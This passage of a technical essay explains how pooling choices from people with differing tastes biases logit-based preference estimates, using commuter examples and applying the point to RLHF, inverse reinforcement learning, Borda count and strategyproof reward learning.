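or about 47%. An observer who applies the logit rule to this share gets log-odds of −0.12 and concludes that the shuttle makes the typical person slightly worse off. If everyone really gained 0.8 minutes, the share would be 69%.

The error comes from the shape of the logit curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. People who gain 5 minutes already take the shuttle almost every time, so a larger gain would hardly change how often they take it. If they saved 50 minutes instead of 5, the average gain would be 18.8 minutes and the pooled log-odds would still be negative.

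*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a case where the error is in the opposite direction. If 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 3 or more, the average is negative, but the pooled choices favour the option however large the loss is. The paper also shows that if the differences between the compared options follow a bell curve, the pooled estimate is proportional to a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the typical variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing a given option. People with stronger preferences choose more consistently, so they get less weight. On the shuttle question, the variance is 0.007 for those who gain and 0.105 for those who lose.

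The pooled estimate also produces wrong forecasts. If the shuttle became 2 minutes faster for everyone, those who were losing time by taking it would break even and take it half the time. This would bring the total to 70%, but the pooled estimate predicts 87%.

Aouad and colleagues prove that pooling gets the direction right if tastes are spread symmetrically around their average. If tastes in the shuttle example followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, about 58% of trips would be by shuttle. The observer would infer a gain of 0.3 minutes, which has the right sign but is less than half the true figure.

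### More people or more choices from each

Economists usually handle varied tastes with a *mixed logit* model, in which the preference θ has a distribution f across people:

P(shuttle) = ∫ σ(λθ) f(θ) dθ

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logit curve. The observer assumes a form for f, often a bell curve, and estimates its mean and spread. A *hierarchical* model also estimates each person's own θ by combining that person's choices with what is common in the population. If the observer knows the two types of staff, the probability that a person gains starts at 40% and rises to 85% after one shuttle trip and 98% after a second. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single program can learn to do this for a new person from a few comparisons of chatbot answers.

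Finding f is hard. Observing one trip per person shows only that 47% take the shuttle, which would also happen if everyone were identical and lost 0.12 minutes by taking it. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by slowing the shuttle by known amounts. The 40% who gain from the shuttle would mostly keep taking it until it was about 5 minutes slower, which would reveal their gain even if each person chose only once. Another method is to observe the same people repeatedly. Over two mornings, 40% of the staff take the shuttle both times, compared with 22% if everyone were alike. If there are exactly two types and λ is known, three mornings per person are enough in principle to find both types' preferences and their shares of the population.

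Without such extra information, no number of people is enough. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, limit everyone's rewards to between 0 and 1 and let each person make one comparison. For any method of choosing an option from these comparisons, they prove that in some populations the best option's average reward is at least about

(λ/2) × (1 + e^−λ) / (1 − e^−λ)

times what the method achieves. At λ = 5 this factor is 2.5, so the method obtains only 40% of the possible average reward.

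*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that even two comparisons from the same person help, because they reveal how much preferences vary. The observer can then correct the logit formula for that variance. But the correction is an approximation for moderate disagreement, and for the shuttle it would predict a share of 21% instead of 47%.

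Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of choices needed per person grows only like log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward that the observer wants to detect. The obvious method, which estimates each person's preference within the possible range and averages the results, can need about 1/Δ² choices per person, and adding more people doesn't remove the bias in its estimates.

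If someone takes the shuttle on W of d mornings, the usual estimate of their preference is log[W/(d − W)]/λ, which is infinite if W is 0 or d. One of Aiyer and Shao's better methods, which is easy to compute, replaces the logarithms with harmonic numbers, H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, to get (H_W − H_(d−W))/λ. On average, this estimate equals the sum of the first d terms of an infinite series for the true preference, so its bias shrinks exponentially as d grows.

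With unlimited staff, this method estimates the shuttle's average gain at −0.08 minutes after 5 mornings per person, 0.02 after 10, 0.20 after 20 and 0.64 after 100. The estimate approaches 0.8 slowly because the people who gain refuse the shuttle only once in about 150 mornings, and until they do, they look just like people who gain far more. Real data sets often have far fewer observations per person. Aiyer and Shao cite LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers, which had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per person.

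More people therefore show more exactly how often a population chooses something, while more choices per person show how much each one cares.

### Equilibrium with varied preferences

When people respond to one another, a forecaster has to solve for the equilibrium with the whole distribution of preferences. Suppose the members of a group are a random draw from a population and don't know one another's tastes. Each of the others then acts with the same average probability p. Someone with preference θ responds to this with probability σ(λ, θ, p), and averaging the responses over θ has to give p again:

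p = E[σ(λ, θ, p)]

At the bridge, λ is 0.2 per minute, an empty crossing saves 10 minutes and each other car adds 2. A third of the drivers now have a child to drop off on the far bank, which makes crossing worth an extra 30 minutes to them. The rest dislike the bridge by 15 minutes, so the average payoff is the same as before. The equation becomes

p = ⅓ σ(0.2[40 − 2(N − 1)p]) + ⅔ σ(0.2[−5 − 2(N − 1)p])

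| | Share on the bridge, 3 drivers | Share on the bridge, 30 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Actual drivers | 47% | 33% |
| Forecast if everyone has the average payoff | 80% | 26% |
| Forecast if everyone has one payoff, fitted to the 3 drivers | 47% | 16% |

Knowing the exact average payoff doesn't help much here. The forecaster who fits a single payoff matches the small group perfectly but predicts five cars in the large one, when the actual number is ten. This forecaster treats the drivers as identical and so expects a queue to deter all of them, but the parents keep crossing however long the queue gets.

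One example with real people is the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough for everyone. Goeree and colleagues saw such large differences between individuals that they also estimated an equilibrium in which the propensity to volunteer varies from person to person. *Application* fits two models of this kind to their data. In one, people differ in how much satisfaction they get from volunteering, and this satisfaction can be negative. In the other, they differ in how much they dislike volunteering when someone else has also volunteered.

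| Group size | Identical people | Varied satisfaction | Varied dislike of duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 52% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 41% | 41% |
| 6 | 31% | 28% | 26% |
| 9 | 24% | 23% | 20% |
| 12 | 20% | 20% | 17% |

The published program for the two varied models has a sign error in one payoff. The error distorts the program's estimates of precision and taste but has little effect on its predicted rates, because the estimates can adjust to compensate. The predicted rates are within a couple of percentage points of Goeree and colleagues' predictions.

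If people's tastes vary, the volunteering rate in groups of three can differ from 50%. Varied tastes also change the predicted probability that nobody volunteers. For identical people, this probability falls from 11% in pairs to 7% in groups of twelve. In the model with varied satisfaction, it falls from 23% to 6%. In the model with varied dislike, it is still 11% in groups of twelve.

Larger groups are also more likely to contain rare types. If 10% of people always volunteer, 73% of groups of three have no such person, compared with 4% of groups of thirty. Studying a single group of three therefore reveals very little about how common these people are.

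### Teachers who almost agree

People in a group sometimes have different versions of a shared goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) studies how to learn from observing many teachers, each acting optimally for their own reward. Every reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each teacher's weights are w⋆ + η, where w⋆ is the same for all teachers and η is random variation. The aim is to find a policy that does well under w⋆.

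Two standard IRL methods pool the recordings and look for a policy with the same average features, such as travel time and distance. Because the reward is a weighted sum of these features, such a policy earns the teachers' average reward. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that with enough teachers, pooling does about as well under w⋆ as copying a randomly chosen teacher. That is a good result if the teachers vary only a little. But the loss compared with the best policy can grow in proportion to the number of features, and adding teachers doesn't eliminate it.

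No method can do better in the worst case, even with infinitely many teachers. Suppose there are three canteens, one fairly good on both taste and price, and the other two each excellent on one and poor on the other. The first is best under the shared weights, but each teacher leans a little towards taste or price. For suitable features, exactly a third of the teachers choose each canteen. Noothigattu and colleagues then add features so that a second set of shared weights makes a different option best and still splits the teachers into thirds. The two cases can't be distinguished from the teachers' choices. If the teachers' variations average out to zero, the shared weights w⋆ also give the average reward, so the average may be impossible to infer from choices even when nobody makes mistakes.

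In less contrived cases, the learner can do better than the teachers. For a single decision with bell-shaped variation, Noothigattu and colleagues search for the shared weights that best reproduce the proportion of teachers choosing each option. In simulations with 500 teachers, this method usually found the all-rounder even when few teachers chose it. Taking the most popular option failed in those cases.

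### Newcomers of a different kind

A growing office rarely hires at random, so its mix of drivers can change. Suppose 10% of its thirty drivers, rather than a third, have a child to drop off across the river. Each type's payoffs and the precision stay the same, but the share of drivers on the bridge in the new equilibrium falls from 33% to 15%.

A forecaster who knows each driver's type can correct for this by *reweighting*, or counting each type in proportion to its share of the new group. In a game, the forecaster has to reweight the payoffs and solve again. In the original group of thirty, the parents crossed 98% of the time and the others 1% of the time. Reweighting those frequencies gives a crossing rate of 11% for the new group, which is too low because some of the others return once the bridge is emptier.

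Reweighting also wastes data. If 90 of 100 records come from one type and 10 from another, but the new group has equal numbers of each, the 10 records must carry half the weight. The 100 records then contain only as much information as about 36 records from the new group would. Reweighting also can't account for a type that is missing from the records.

The worst problem is selection on tastes that the forecaster can't see. Suppose people who gain from the shuttle are twice as likely to accept a job at the office as people who don't, and applicants otherwise resemble the existing staff. Then 57% of newcomers gain from it, and newcomers use it for 62% of their trips instead of 47%. Weighting by age and address won't reveal this if people of the same age on the same street feel differently about the shuttle. Observing one trip by each of 100 newcomers probably would, because the standard error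 is 5 percentage points and the difference is 15.

Liu and Lin assume that firms' payoffs, patience and noise stay the same from one market to the next. Carrying preferences over to newcomers requires a similar assumption about people.

### Whose minutes count

A planner deciding whether to keep the shuttle needs to compare one person's gain with another's loss. But choices still reveal only the product λθ, which is 5 for some people and −2 for the rest. The average gain of 0.8 is calculated with λ = 1 for everybody. If the people who gain are twice as precise as the others (λ = 2 rather than 1), their gain is only 2.5 and the average is −0.2.

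Researchers can measure how many minutes each person saves, but a minute may matter more to a nurse who is late for a shift than to someone with a free morning. They usually assume a rate for comparing one person's gains with another's. Aiyer and Shao give everyone the same known λ. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a paper on robots that serve several people at once, makes each person's rewards add up to 1. This gives someone who barely cares about the outcome as much total weight as someone whose livelihood depends on it.

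Averaging people's rewards is only one way to combine them. Aouad and colleagues justify it with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, but a planner might prefer to help whoever is worst off. People's choices don't provide enough information to apply that rule, because they don't determine a constant in each person's rewards, and that constant can change who is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards ranks the options the same way for all the rewards that fit the data. Equal weights are the natural default, but Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

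### What pooled preference learning computes

Chatbot developers face this problem on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a program uses the logit rule to fit a single reward to their comparisons. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with a high reward.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the comparisons but is missing from the data, such as who made each one. They prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by *Borda count*, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking matches the ranking by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for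 every answer.

In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers are well off. These customers slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose, for illustration, that the information makes 80% of customers worse off by 1 unit and 20% better off by 20 units. The average gain is 3.2 units, but customers choose the answer without the information in 80% of comparisons. The company's sample is skewed, but even with a representative sample, its method would ignore how much the grant matters to the students who need it.

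Borda count can also favour an answer that nobody much likes. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader who rate summaries as follows.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Comparisons won (λ = 1) | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward and wins the most comparisons.

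The count depends on the alternatives, so it also depends on which pairs the company asks about. Shirali and colleagues estimated different political groups' rewards for the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the ranking for 20% of the questions and the top answer for 9%. This dependence remains even with unlimited comparisons.

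Researchers have proposed several methods to reduce these errors. Aouad and colleagues fit only the direction of each comparison, which recovers the average ranking if tastes are symmetric. In tests that did not assume symmetry, on simulated people modelled on real ones, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a spread of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on data that mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness. For prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the standard reward was higher for the harmful answer 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the low end of their spread reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell only from 68% to 66%.

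*Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the single reward with a search for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's worst-case loss is about the smallest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. The loss from RLHF can be at least twice as large, and it can grow exponentially with λ when training has to keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour.

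Majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no single reward reproduces the votes. With three options and all rankings equally likely, the probability of such a cycle levels off at about 9% as the number of voters grows, and it approaches certainty only as the number of options grows. So the result that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites, that a cycle becomes almost certain as more people take part, can't hold for every set of options. A planner can still average people's rewards when there is a cycle, if the planner can find out what those rewards are.

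### Reasons to mislead

People who know that their choices will shape a shared policy may choose differently. If a thermostat averages two people's settings and one of them sets 24 degrees, the other, who wants 20, can get it by setting 16.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* finds the same behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Two simulated people each demonstrated a route through a grid, and a robot pooled the routes, inferred one reward and acted on it. When the two people wanted similar things, the second did best by demonstrating her favourite route. But when the first person cared only about something the second found worthless, the second did better by demonstrating a misleading route that shifted the inferred reward toward what she wanted.

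If people care mostly about what the robot does later, a classic theorem about voting applies. A deterministic method of choosing the robot's behavior can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. Honest demonstrations become more attractive when the demonstrated routes also affect the people who choose them, because those people then bear the drawbacks of a misleading route.

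A larger group limits some kinds of manipulation. If a thermostat averages the settings of 30 colleagues and 29 of them choose 24, the person who wants 20 would have to enter −96. But one person's influence doesn't always shrink as the group grows. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, construct a case in which one person exaggerates a preference about something nobody cares about, and the learned policy becomes almost as bad as possible for the group.

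They also prove that, in a group of k people, a method that never rewards lying can do k times worse than the best policy. One such method is *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and does what they want. It is the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). Lying is pointless because a person's answer matters only if the method picks them. In the shuttle example, random dictatorship would keep the service 40% of the time, so the expected average gain would be 0.32 minutes instead of 0.8.

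Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each person's reward weights separately and takes the median of each weight, with an allowance for uncertainty. Exaggerated answers have little effect because one person can't move a median far. The guarantee needs extra assumptions, because a median can differ from an average (for the shuttle, the median is a loss of 2 minutes). Under those assumptions, the bound on the loss has one part that shrinks as the group grows and another proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of people and n is the number of comparisons each person makes. Going from 3 people to 30 without increasing the second part takes 100 times as many comparisons from each person.
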